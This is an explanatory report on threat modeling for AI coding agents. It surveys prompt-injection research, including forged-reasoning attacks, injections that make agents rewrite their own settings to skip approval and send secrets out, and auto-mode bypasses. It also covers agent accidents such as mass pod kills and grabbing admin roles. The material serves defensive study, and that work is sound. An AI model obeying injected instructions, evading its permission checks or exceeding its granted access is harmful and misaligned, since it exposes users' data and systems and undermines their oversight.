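# Threat Modeling for AI Coding Agents and the Dispute over Prompt Injection

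## Coding agents, prompt injection and threat models

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits software, runs commands and uses other tools to carry out a programming task. Some of what it reads comes from strangers, such as bug reports, web pages and the documentation of other people's packages. Prompt injection is text that gets an AI system to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Because a coding agent can run commands, a successful injection can give the attacker access to the user's files, passwords and servers. Security practitioners disagree about whether this is an emergency or a minor problem, even when they are looking at the same product.

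Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is one such product. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most of its subscribers, which means an automated classifier, not the user, decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in that mode. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, responded the next day in a piece of the same title (Willison, 2026). He wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He had earlier predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026, referring to the space shuttle, and hoped he would be wrong.

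Practitioners also disagree about whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability. Thacker (2025), a bug bounty hunter who earns rewards by reporting security flaws to companies, argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that injection is usually just the way an attack is delivered. He estimated that around 95% of the time, the actual flaw is what the application lets the model do afterwards, which developers can often fix. Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied that a weakness is still a weakness when people have to live with it, just as being close to the public is still a risk for the Pope even though his mission requires it.

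### One ordinary session

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, divide AI programming tools into three generations: code completion from 2020, chat assistants from 2022 and agents from 2024. A chat assistant returns text that the developer has to apply, while an agent applies the changes itself.

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code from a terminal in a project's folder and asks it to fix the failing tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what would likely happen. The agent runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, opens and edits them, and runs the tests again. A language model picks each step. A program around the model, called the harness, executes the step and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next one. The loop can run through dozens of actions while the developer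 watches, interrupts or does something else.

The model works only from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The window holds the developer's request, Anthropic's instructions, a file of standing instructions for the project, the contents of opened files and the output of commands. The developer wrote only part of this. Maloyan and Namiot list the places where an outsider can put text: bug reports, proposed code changes, comments in source code, readme files, package manifests, web pages and the descriptions of third-party tools. Many developers also connect their agents to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links, and the replies from those services enter the same window.

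Anthropic says of its coding agent, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In a command-line session, the agent works with the developer's own permissions. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, described how hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing projects, could steer a coding agent into using the developer's access rights to reach sensitive data.

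Permission settings reduce this risk. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command, but it doesn't need approval to run a built-in set of read-only commands or to read files inside the project folder. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. A stranger's text that is already in the project folder can therefore reach the model without the developer's approval, and the permission checks apply mostly to what the agent does next.

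### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types instructions into the system's own input. An attacker can also inject instructions indirectly, without access to the system, by placing them in content the model will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a company that uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The user of a coding agent is normally the person who needs protecting, so the relevant threat is indirect injection.

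The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. An attacker enters a fragment of database code into a web form, for example, and a poorly written application passes it to the database as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database engine can't interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains.

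A language model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Nothing in that operation treats instructions differently from data. Developers wrap parts of the sequence in tags that mark who is speaking, and they train models to give some tags priority over others. But the tags are also text in the sequence, and the model's learned response to them can fail.

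*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that Willison discussed in June 2026, reports that models judge where a passage comes from more by its style than by its tags. Text written like a model's private reasoning could pass for that reasoning even when it arrived as outside input. When the researchers reworded the attack texts so that they no longer matched that style but meant the same to a human reader, the average success rate in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%.

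David C concludes from the missing separation that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. The essay compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only lower the likelihood of an attack or the harm it does. The optimists don't really dispute that a complete fix may be impossible, but they do dispute how much this matters in practice. Anthropic writes that auto mode relies on classification and so does not eliminate risk, and Thacker grants that injection itself may be unavoidable.

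### Jailbreaks and accidents

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Willison (2024) criticized this confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves his wording. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, for instance to get instructions for making a drug. Prompt injection, as Willison defines it, attacks an application and requires that the application join trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. A jailbreaker is typically the user, working against the vendor's rules, while an injector usually works against the user.

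Agents also do damage when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices, all of which auto mode stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the last, the task called for read-only access to billing records, but the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. Willison treats such accidents as a separate problem from injection and worries about them less. The distinction affects measurement because the accident rate in normal use helps predict next month's rate, whereas an attacker looks for the one case that fails.

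Not every attack on an agent is a prompt injection. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious download could make Claude Code run hostile code. Willison first classified this as prompt injection. Three days later he added a correction, after a reader pointed out that the model had never followed a malicious instruction. It had done ordinary work in an environment an attacker had prepared.

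### Four questions

In threat modeling, security engineers write a structured account of what a system is, what could go wrong, how likely and how bad that is, and what people will do about it. The most common outline comes from Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains its wording, which took from 2006 to 2014 to settle.

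The first question is "What are we working on?" Teams often answer it with a data flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, data stores and outside parties, and the data moving between them. A whiteboard sketch is enough, though. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" leads people to analyze the whole system, including parts nobody is about to change.

The next question is "What can go wrong?", which he deliberately keeps open-ended so that people without security training can answer it. Specialists add structure with tools such as STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, or attack trees, which break a harmful outcome into steps.

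In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it by dropping the feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", covers whether the analysis worked and whether it was worth the time.

Shostack insists that all threat modeling has a perspective and goes better when people state it. A theme of his academic work is that a system's makers and outside analysts have access to different information and have different options. With coding agents, for example, Anthropic can retrain a model or change a default, a company that uses Claude Code can restrict the machine it runs on, and an outside researcher can probe the finished product but can't change it.

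Threat modeling varies a good deal in practice, despite the shared outline. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 security practitioners at seven large organizations. All thought threat modeling was important, but they had no common definition of it. Most talked about finding threats and weaknesses, while fewer mentioned particular attackers or asked what exactly they wanted to protect.

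### A bug report from a stranger

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose an open-source project has a public bug tracker where anyone with a free account can file a report. The maintainers set up a coding agent that starts whenever a report arrives. It reads the report, finds the relevant code, tries to reproduce the bug and labels the report. In March 2026, Willison described a similar setup at a project called Cline, where Claude Code triaged every new report and had permission to run commands.

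An *asset* is anything the maintainers want to protect. Here that includes the source code, any passwords or access keys on the machine where the agent runs, and the users who trust and install the project's releases.

The *attacker* is anyone who might target those assets, and a useful threat model specifies what that person can and can't do. Maloyan and Namiot rank attackers on three levels. The lowest, a "content injector", can post bug reports, code comments and web pages but has no access to private repositories, and this example requires nothing more. Attackers on the higher levels can also publish tools for agents, or tamper with network traffic. Even the strongest can't rewrite the agent's built-in instructions or intercept what the user tells it. An attacker's goals might include stealing data, planting malicious code and gaining lasting access.

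A *trust boundary* is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The triage agent has at least two. The stranger's report crosses one when it enters the context window, and the model itself does not enforce a separation there. Another lies between the model and the machine that runs its commands. There, conventional software can refuse a command or confine it to a sandbox, an enforced limit on which files, networks and programs a process can reach.

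*Likelihood* depends on both how often attackers try and how often an attempt works. Tests of agents measure the second. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn and vendors patch, and an obscure project may never face an attempt.

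*Impact* is how much harm a successful attack would do. David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do. If the agent can only attach labels, the worst outcome is some wrong labels. If it can also run commands on a machine with access keys and an open internet connection, it has what Willison, in *Prompt injection*, calls the lethal trifecta: private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Impact also depends on whether the maintainers can undo the harm. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a bad edit is usually reversible, but Anthropic warns that those copies don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases.

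*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after existing controls are taken into account. The maintainers might stop the agent from running commands, which eliminates most of the danger but also prevents it from trying to reproduce bugs. They might instead keep the commands, add a sandbox and a classifier, and then estimate what could still get through and how much harm it would do. If they find that risk tolerable, they accept it in Shostack's sense. If they don't, David C advises that the job may not be a good use for a language model.

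## How a threat model of an AI agent is built and scored

### Drawing the system

The maintainers of the bug-triage agent could begin their threat model with a data flow diagram. The outside parties would be the stranger who files a report and the company that hosts the language model. The processes would be the harness and the command shell, and the data stores would be the bug tracker, the source code and the file that holds the access keys. Arrows would lead from the stranger to the tracker, from the tracker to the harness, back and forth between the harness and the model, and from the harness through the shell to the files and the internet. The maintainers would then mark the trust boundaries that the arrows cross.

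*MATRA*, a method published in May 2026 for scoring the risks of an AI agent in one particular deployment, first uses such a diagram to identify the assets (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026). It later uses the diagram's arrows and boundaries to find the routes an attacker could take.

Agents are hard to diagram because, as Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* points out, an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. It can be a trusted insider for one process and a potentially hostile outsider for another. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) adds that an ordinary application's trust boundaries mostly stay the same while it runs, whereas an agent's model selects which ones to cross as it goes. A single message might lead the agent to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the result to a web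 address. The diagram therefore has to include everything the agent could reach, even if the maintainers expect it to use only a small part.

### STRIDE, one component at a time

Many teams then go through the diagram with STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. They take each component or boundary in turn and ask whether any of six types of threat applies. For the triage agent, the answers might look like this:

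| Threat type | Meaning | Example for the triage agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger files a report under a name that resembles a maintainer's |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | The agent alters source files that it should only read |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that nobody can trace | No record links a command to the report that prompted it |
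| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | The agent copies an access key into a public comment |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of reports uses up the agent's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | A stranger with a free account runs commands through the agent |

Prompt injection can cause most of the six items on this list but isn't one of them, so an analyst who works only from the list has to identify it as a cause.

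Schneider (2026), who reviews the security of AI agents for companies, objects in *Threat modeling agentic AI* that this procedure misses the attacks that make agents different. Schneider describes a corporate assistant that reads email and internal documents. A reviewer passes every component because the mailbox requires a login, the retrieval system filters the documents it takes in, only authorized staff can change the model's instructions, and every tool is on an approved list and checks permissions.

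An attack can still get through without anyone forging an identity, breaking a login or altering a program. A stranger's email arrives, the assistant later retrieves it as relevant, the text changes the assistant's plan, and the assistant sends data out through a permitted tool. Schneider gives the real example of EchoLeak, a critical vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the victim.

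OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a nonprofit best known for its lists of common software flaws, gives the same warning. Even when every tool enforces its own restrictions, an agent can get around them by combining tools, for example by fetching sensitive data with one tool and putting it in a reply that the wrong person can see.

Leath and Huang found a similar pattern when they scanned a sample agent with five tools. Four of the findings were of medium severity, and each was a place where data passed between components without a check. A team might reasonably have put off fixing any one of them, but together they meant that nothing checked the data between the user's message and the database. They were promoting their own scanning tool, so their comparison with older methods deserves some skepticism, but a reader can follow the chain they describe without trusting the tool.

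The usual reply is that analysts can model the whole attack path. Schneider agrees that the system doesn't look compliant if "you STRIDE the attack path". The complaint is therefore about applying STRIDE one component at a time, which is more a habit of its users than a property of its six threat types. Schneider's own procedure starts wherever outside text can enter. The analyst follows the text through the agent's planning, tools, memory and any other agents it talks to, and asks at each step what could go wrong and what happens if the control there fails.

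Software can do part of this work. *ATAG* (2025) describes a program that joins attack steps into paths wherever the goal of one step is the precondition of the next, and then ranks the paths by risk.

I think the reply mostly succeeds, but it has a cost.

Someone has to think of each path or the steps that make it up, and the number of paths grows with each tool the agent has. Leath and Huang's scanner produced 204 recommended mitigations for one moderately complex agent.

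### Attack trees

An attack tree keeps this growth manageable because the analyst starts from the harm and works backward. MATRA's version draws on a 1999 article by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Below the harm, the analyst separates the steps that must all succeed from the alternative ways of achieving each step.

For the triage agent, the harm might be that a stranger obtains the project's access keys. For that to happen, the agent has to follow the stranger's instructions, and the keys have to leave the machine. The instructions could arrive in the report, in an attached log or on a web page the report links to. The keys could leave through a network request, a public comment or a change to a public repository.

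The distinction between "all of these" and "any of these" determines what a defense has to block. The attacker needs only one of the three ways out, so the maintainers have to close all three. Doing so keeps the attacker from getting the keys, even if every way of planting instructions stays open.

### What the catalogs add

Several organizations publish catalogs of known threats, so analysts don't have to think up every attack route themselves. OWASP's guide lists 17 threats, from memory poisoning (planting false information in what an agent remembers) to supply chain compromise, and suggests mitigations for each. It also includes questions that narrow the list, such as whether the agent decides its own steps and whether it relies on stored memory. OWASP deliberately leaves the choice of threat modeling method to the reader.

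Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced a shorter OWASP list in December 2025, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its ten entries run from "agent goal hijack", where hidden instructions redirect an agent, to "rogue agents", which act against their users' interests without an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these "are not theoretical risks" and name an example for six of them. But their announcement gives no example for the other four, which include cascading failures and insecure communication between agents.

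MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, publishes ATLAS, a catalog of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) describes an edition with 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The security company Zenity says its collaboration with MITRE added 14 techniques and subtechniques specific to agents. ATLAS also labels techniques by the evidence behind them, which is useful in a dispute where one side cites laboratory attacks and the other asks for cases with real victims. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident.

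In the *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), analysts used the catalog to study OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run commands, browse the web and send messages. They matched reported incidents to ATLAS techniques and mitigations. They also drew the sequence of steps to identify the "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on.

MAESTRO, proposed in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), sorts threats by where they arise. Its original seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem. Schneider uses the layers as a final check that the analysis hasn't skipped part of the system. The Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body that publishes MAESTRO, has since expanded it to ten layers.

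According to the consulting firm Thoughtworks in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the main benefit of such a catalog is a shared vocabulary, without which teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But the triage agent's maintainers still have to work out which entries apply to their setup, how likely each one is there, and how much harm it would do. OWASP tells readers to identify and address the threats in their own threat model. In May 2026 it published a table linking its Top 10 to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Schneider points out that document's caveat that the table "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

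*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applied MAESTRO to OpenClaw's code and rated injection through messaging channels "Critical". Van hamme and colleagues examined the same program in one deployment. A scenario that began with an injected message scored anywhere from the middle to the top of their scale, depending on what the agent could do afterwards.

### MATRA, from diagram to score

The deployment is imaginary but follows OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. A solo developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw to look into errors, deploy fixes and answer customer email, instructing it through the messaging app Telegram. The agent can run shell commands, and its working folder holds the product's source code and the password to the live customer database. OpenClaw is a general assistant, but in this role it does much of what a coding agent does.

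**System analysis.** The analysts draw the data flow diagram and list seven assets: access credentials, messaging accounts, working files, the agent's memory, the agent application, the database and the service's customers. The customers count as an asset because an attacker who controls the agent could send them fraudulent messages in the developer's name.

**Impact ratings.** The analysts next choose the threat sources that have both a motive and a way in, which here are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accident. For each asset, they ask the system's owner how badly the business would suffer if someone exposed it, altered it or made it unavailable. "Low" means limited harm and a quick recovery, "Moderate" means noticeable losses that take effort to repair, and "High" means major disruption or loss, with a long recovery or none. This step produces nine scenarios,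 eight of which rate High.

Each scenario becomes the top of an attack tree. Below it are the objectives, all of which the attacker must achieve. Under each objective are the techniques for achieving it, taken from the catalogs, and then the routes that the diagram shows are available in this particular system.

For each route, the analysts first compare the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires. They then estimate how likely the route is to succeed given the controls in place. A lookup table combines the two ratings into a likelihood for the route. For example, if an attacker with little skill tries a route that requires moderate skill, the fit is Moderate. The route's likelihood is then High if the controls leave a High chance of success, and Low if they leave a Low chance. But when the route is easy for the attacker, the likelihood is at least Moderate, however good the controls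 are.

To get from routes to a whole scenario, the analysts take the highest likelihood among the routes to each objective, since an attacker will presumably choose the easiest one. They then take the lowest of those results across the objectives, since all of them must succeed:

*Scenario likelihood = the minimum, across objectives, of the maximum likelihood among each objective's routes*

*Risk = scenario likelihood × impact*

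A second table gives the final rating:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

MATRA's scores equal the product of two ratings, with Low counted as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3. They only rank risks within that method. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a threat model of an agent that monitors networks, instead multiplies probability, impact and ease of exploitation, each rated from 1 to 3. A score of 9 is a high priority on that scale, which goes up to 27, but it is the worst possible score in MATRA.

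### The customer-data example

In Van hamme and colleagues' most detailed example, a malicious customer tries to obtain other customers' personal details and booking records. The customer has little technical skill but can legitimately reach the agent through the support email address. The attack requires achieving two objectives, steering the agent and getting the data out. The impact is High because disclosing personal data has regulatory consequences.

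OpenClaw runs without a sandbox by default. The agent reads the customer's email, so the likelihood of an attacker steering it is High. The likelihood of an attacker getting data out is also High, because the agent can send it through shell commands, email or its Telegram replies.

The developer then turns on a sandbox that has no network access. Shell commands can no longer send data out, but the messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the agent can still send data by email. Its Telegram replies can also leak data, because the app automatically loads some of the content they link to. The highest likelihood among the remaining routes is still High, so the score doesn't change.

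Once the developer restricts which addresses the agent can email and adds a filter that removes or rewrites suspicious links in its replies, every way for data to leave the agent is now rated Low.

| Controls | Steering the agent | Getting the data out | Lower of the two | Impact | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | High (3) | High (3) | 3 | High (3) | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Sandbox | High (3) | High (3) | 3 | High (3) | 3 × 3 = 9 |
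| Sandbox, restricted email and filtered replies | High (3) | Low (1) | 1 | High (3) | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Van hamme and colleagues rate the likelihood of injection High in every row because the agent is supposed to read customer email and because, like David C, they think no current defense can eliminate injection. They assume this in the example, so the example can't count as evidence for it. Someone who put more weight on Anthropic's test of auto mode might well dispute the rating. The example does show that, under this rule, a developer can cut the risk score by two thirds without making the model any harder to fool.

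The sandbox closes a real attack route, but the score in the sandbox row does not reflect this because an equally easy route remains. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the score with a view of all the feasible routes together, under which the sandbox does count as an improvement.

### The database example

The same method covers accidents, in which no attacker is involved. In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition about payment, so it cancels paid bookings as well. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system starts issuing refunds.

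Again, the model must make such an error, whose likelihood the analysts rate as Moderate, and the faulty command must change the data, which they rate as High because the agent has full write access. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate (2), and the impact is High (3), so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database role, the second likelihood falls to Low (1), and the risk becomes 1 × 3 = 3.

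With the read-only role, the model still makes mistakes as often as before. The role also blocks the correct version of the command, so the developer would have to cancel the bookings some other way. Van hamme and colleagues list an alternative that keeps the agent more useful, in which a person confirms each change before it becomes permanent.

In the table of impact ratings, accidental corruption of the database is Moderate and deliberate corruption is High. MATRA gives each scenario the highest rating across threat sources, so accidental corruption is also scored as High.

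A sandbox doesn't help here, because the agent needs to reach the database to do its job. It also doesn't help in a third scenario, where a competitor gets the agent to overload the database with resource-intensive queries. Limits on those queries lower the risk score from 9 to 3.

### How far to trust the numbers

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods rest on expert judgment. They try to limit the effect of this subjectivity by using only three grades and recording a rating for every node in the tree, so that a critic can see which judgment to challenge. Two experts might still disagree about a node, and a one-grade difference can change the final score from 9 to 6. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that results from attack tests or operating logs could improve the ratings. *ATAG* partly does this, since its risk score for an agent multiplies impact by an attack success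 rate, which testers can measure.

They also warn that their rule may understate risk when several moderate paths interact. Because the rule takes only the highest likelihood for each objective, five Moderate routes count the same as one. If five independent routes each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 83%. The rule can also overstate risk. If an attack required two independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, both would succeed only a quarter of the time, but taking the minimum gives the pair the same rating as one step alone.

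A tree can also be incomplete, since it contains only what the analysts know about or find in their catalogs. Van hamme and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method on only one agent, in an invented business. They haven't shown that deployments scoring 9 suffer more incidents than those scoring 3.

### A threat model from a vendor

GitHub has published a threat model for GitHub Agentic Workflows, its product that lets a project run a coding agent (Copilot, Claude or Codex) automatically when something happens in the project's repository, such as a stranger filing a bug report. This setup is close to that of the triage agent.

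GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts with GitHub's ordinary automation, which puts everything in a job into one trust domain. An agent there could read credentials, interfere with other tools and contact any server. GitHub therefore assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and misuse permitted ones.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes that an attacker may take full control of an untrusted component, such as the container the agent runs in, and make it do anything within its privileges. The attacker may then try to reach other components' memory, open unintended communication channels, abuse legitimate ones, or interfere with the surrounding software by departing from the expected sequence of steps. The model assumes that the attacker can't compromise the hardware or break the cryptography, and it excludes side channels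 and covert channels, which leak information through things like timing.

The document describes GitHub's three layers of defense and how each could fail. The lowest layer isolates the agent with a virtual machine, containers and a firewall, and fails if one of those has a vulnerability. The middle layer is the configuration that sets what the agent can connect to and which components hold which credentials. It fails if the settings are wrong or too permissive. The top layer divides the work into stages and limits what can pass from one to the next. It fails if the plan for those stages is wrong or gives a stage too much freedom.

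The top layer bears most directly on prompt injection. While the agent runs, it can read the repository but can't change it. To post a comment or propose a code change, it places a request in a buffer. After the agent stops, other software checks whether the project allows that type of change, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A second AI agent then looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can stop the whole job. This reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker might fool it too, but it has no permission to write anything.

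GitHub also keeps credentials away from the agent. A separate component holds the key to the language model and forwards the agent's requests. The agent can't be completely cut off from the files on the machine it runs on, because it needs compilers and other programs stored there. GitHub therefore gives it read-only access to most of the machine's files and hides selected folders. GitHub acknowledges that an agent without secrets, whose changes are all checked, could still misuse its tools or try to escape, so it logs activity at every trust boundary.

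Neither document includes ratings for likelihood or impact. Maintainers who adopt the product can learn what GitHub assumes and which failures it has planned for, but they have to judge the residual risk for their own repository.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* contains a shorter threat model, organized by cause. An agent might do something dangerous because it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has injected instructions, or the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. In all four cases, Anthropic's response is to block the action. It tuned the classifier to overeagerness and honest mistakes because its internal testing had supplied examples of those. By default, the classifier treats only the current code repository as trusted, and users can add their own servers and services.

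A threat model's exclusions can matter as much as what it covers. The published threat model of Apache Magpie, an open-source framework for agents that help maintain software projects, excludes both the language model provider's infrastructure and the sandbox of whichever coding agent runs it. Magpie configures and relies on that sandbox, but treats defects in it as the responsibility of the sandbox's maker. Makers and outsiders don't always agree on what counts as a defect. *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a white paper by Alex Plaskett of the security firm NCC Group, who examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Plaskett argues that the line between intended behavior and a vulnerability has often been unclear, because these products are meant to run commands and work with files.

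## The case that the danger is serious and unsolved

Willison and Rehberger think developers rely too heavily on AI models to resist prompt injection, and security agencies in five countries give advice that largely agrees with them. Willison concedes a fair amount to the optimists. He wrote in June 2026 that the labs' training does seem to make these attacks much harder to pull off, and in August that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action. He doubts that either is enough when a successful attack could do irreversible damage. The argument goes roughly like this:

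1. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from text that only sounds like them.
2. A coding agent turns that mistake into an action, such as running a command.
3. Attackers can retry and adapt, so a high block rate doesn't guarantee that the next attempt will fail.
4. Therefore, only limits that ordinary software enforces from outside the model put a ceiling on the damage.

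### How a model judges who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that models confuse the sources of text. A model might ignore a command on a web page because it uses the surrounding tags to identify the text as tool output. It might also ignore the command because the wording resembles attacks from its training, but then an unfamiliar attack could still work.

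To find out which was happening, the researchers wrote attacks that included a short passage of forged reasoning, which imitated the style of the target model's private reasoning and justified doing what the attacker wanted. They tested six OpenAI models: two open-weight models, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5. They tried each attack once.

The first test used 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark in ordinary chats. In the second, an agent with a command shell had to summarize Wikipedia pages, each containing a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server.

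| Setting | Attack | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Plain request or standard jailbreak | 0–4% |
| Chat | Request with forged reasoning | 17–52% for the GPT-5 models, over 80% for the other three |
| Chat | Request with forged reasoning, reworded in a normal style | 10% on average, down from 61% |
| Agent | Ordinary injection | 0–2%, except 26% for the smallest open-weight model |
| Agent | Injection with forged reasoning | 56–70% |

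The drop from 61% to 10% that Willison quoted therefore comes from jailbreaking in a chat, not from hijacking an agent. The persuasiveness of the forged arguments doesn't seem to matter much, though rewording may have reduced it. Absurd justifications, such as the color of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

Ye and colleagues also studied the internal activity of four open-weight models. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognize from that activity which tag surrounded the text. They then put real users' messages inside tool tags, as happens in an injection. The classifier still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, depending on the model.

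In another 1,000 attacks on an agent, the researchers changed only the text around the malicious command. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly.

This is good evidence that the tags failed to separate sources in these models, but it doesn't show that they must fail in every future model. The study included no Claude models, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Ye and colleagues expect labs to train models to spot forged reasoning, but think attackers will then find another style or phrasing that works. An optimist could also point out that ordinary injections against the agent mostly failed.

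Coding makes the problem harder because agents often have to follow strangers' instructions to do the work. Willison's example is a third-party package whose documentation tells developers to run a setup step before the tests. Even if that step downloads a malicious program, the instruction looks like any other setup instruction. He wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this.

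### From a mistake to an action

In August 2025 Rehberger published a report a day on security flaws in AI tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarizes the reports from the first fifteen days, which covered Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Devin and several other products. In many of the reports, planted text got an agent to run commands or send private data to an outsider.

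Some of the attacks got around the user's approval. The agent had permission to edit files, including its own settings file, so an injection could make it change those settings and run commands without asking. Rehberger calls the wider pattern the "AI Kill Chain", in which an injection creates a confused deputy that uses a tool automatically.

Vendors fixed some of these flaws but left others open after the 90 or 120 days that researchers usually allow. Willison thought that fixing most of the others would have made the tools much less useful. "Some of these systems are simply insecure as designed," he wrote. The reports show that an injection could let an attacker run commands and steal data in many products. But they are more than a year old, and Rehberger was attacking his own test setups, so they give little indication of how often such an attack would work today.

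### Attackers can retry and adapt

A block rate measures only the attacks in the test. A real attacker can study the defense and then write a new attack, as suggested by the title of *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper on adaptive attacks. Ye and colleagues cite research in which human testers and adaptive attacks approached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

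Attackers can also practice in private. Anyone can subscribe to Claude Code, try hundreds of variations on their own machine, and use only the best one on other people. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Such logging is sensible for a company's custom-built agent, but it won't reveal practice runs on the attacker's own copy of a public product.

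The attack on auto mode that Rehberger published in August 2026 shows what a test can miss. According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, it wasn't among the 72 scenarios in Anthropic's commissioned test. The attack's main version worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger noted that these samples are tiny. Each step looked reasonable on its own, and the classifier didn't catch the combination. In a few runs, Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup.

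This attack shows that auto mode can let hostile code run, though it doesn't contradict the zero in Anthropic's test because it wasn't a prompt injection. Crosley reports that Anthropic didn't treat the finding as a vulnerability. The company's position was that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with limits on network access. Willison and Rehberger would agree, but they object that Anthropic also advertises a 0% attack success rate, which could lead users to think they don't need the isolation.

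### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns developers about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

The theft needs all three conditions, so removing any one is meant to be enough to prevent it. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing. If the agent never reads outsiders' text, they can't use that text to instruct it. If it can't send anything out, an attacker may still fool it but won't receive the data. MATRA's scoring rule follows the same logic.

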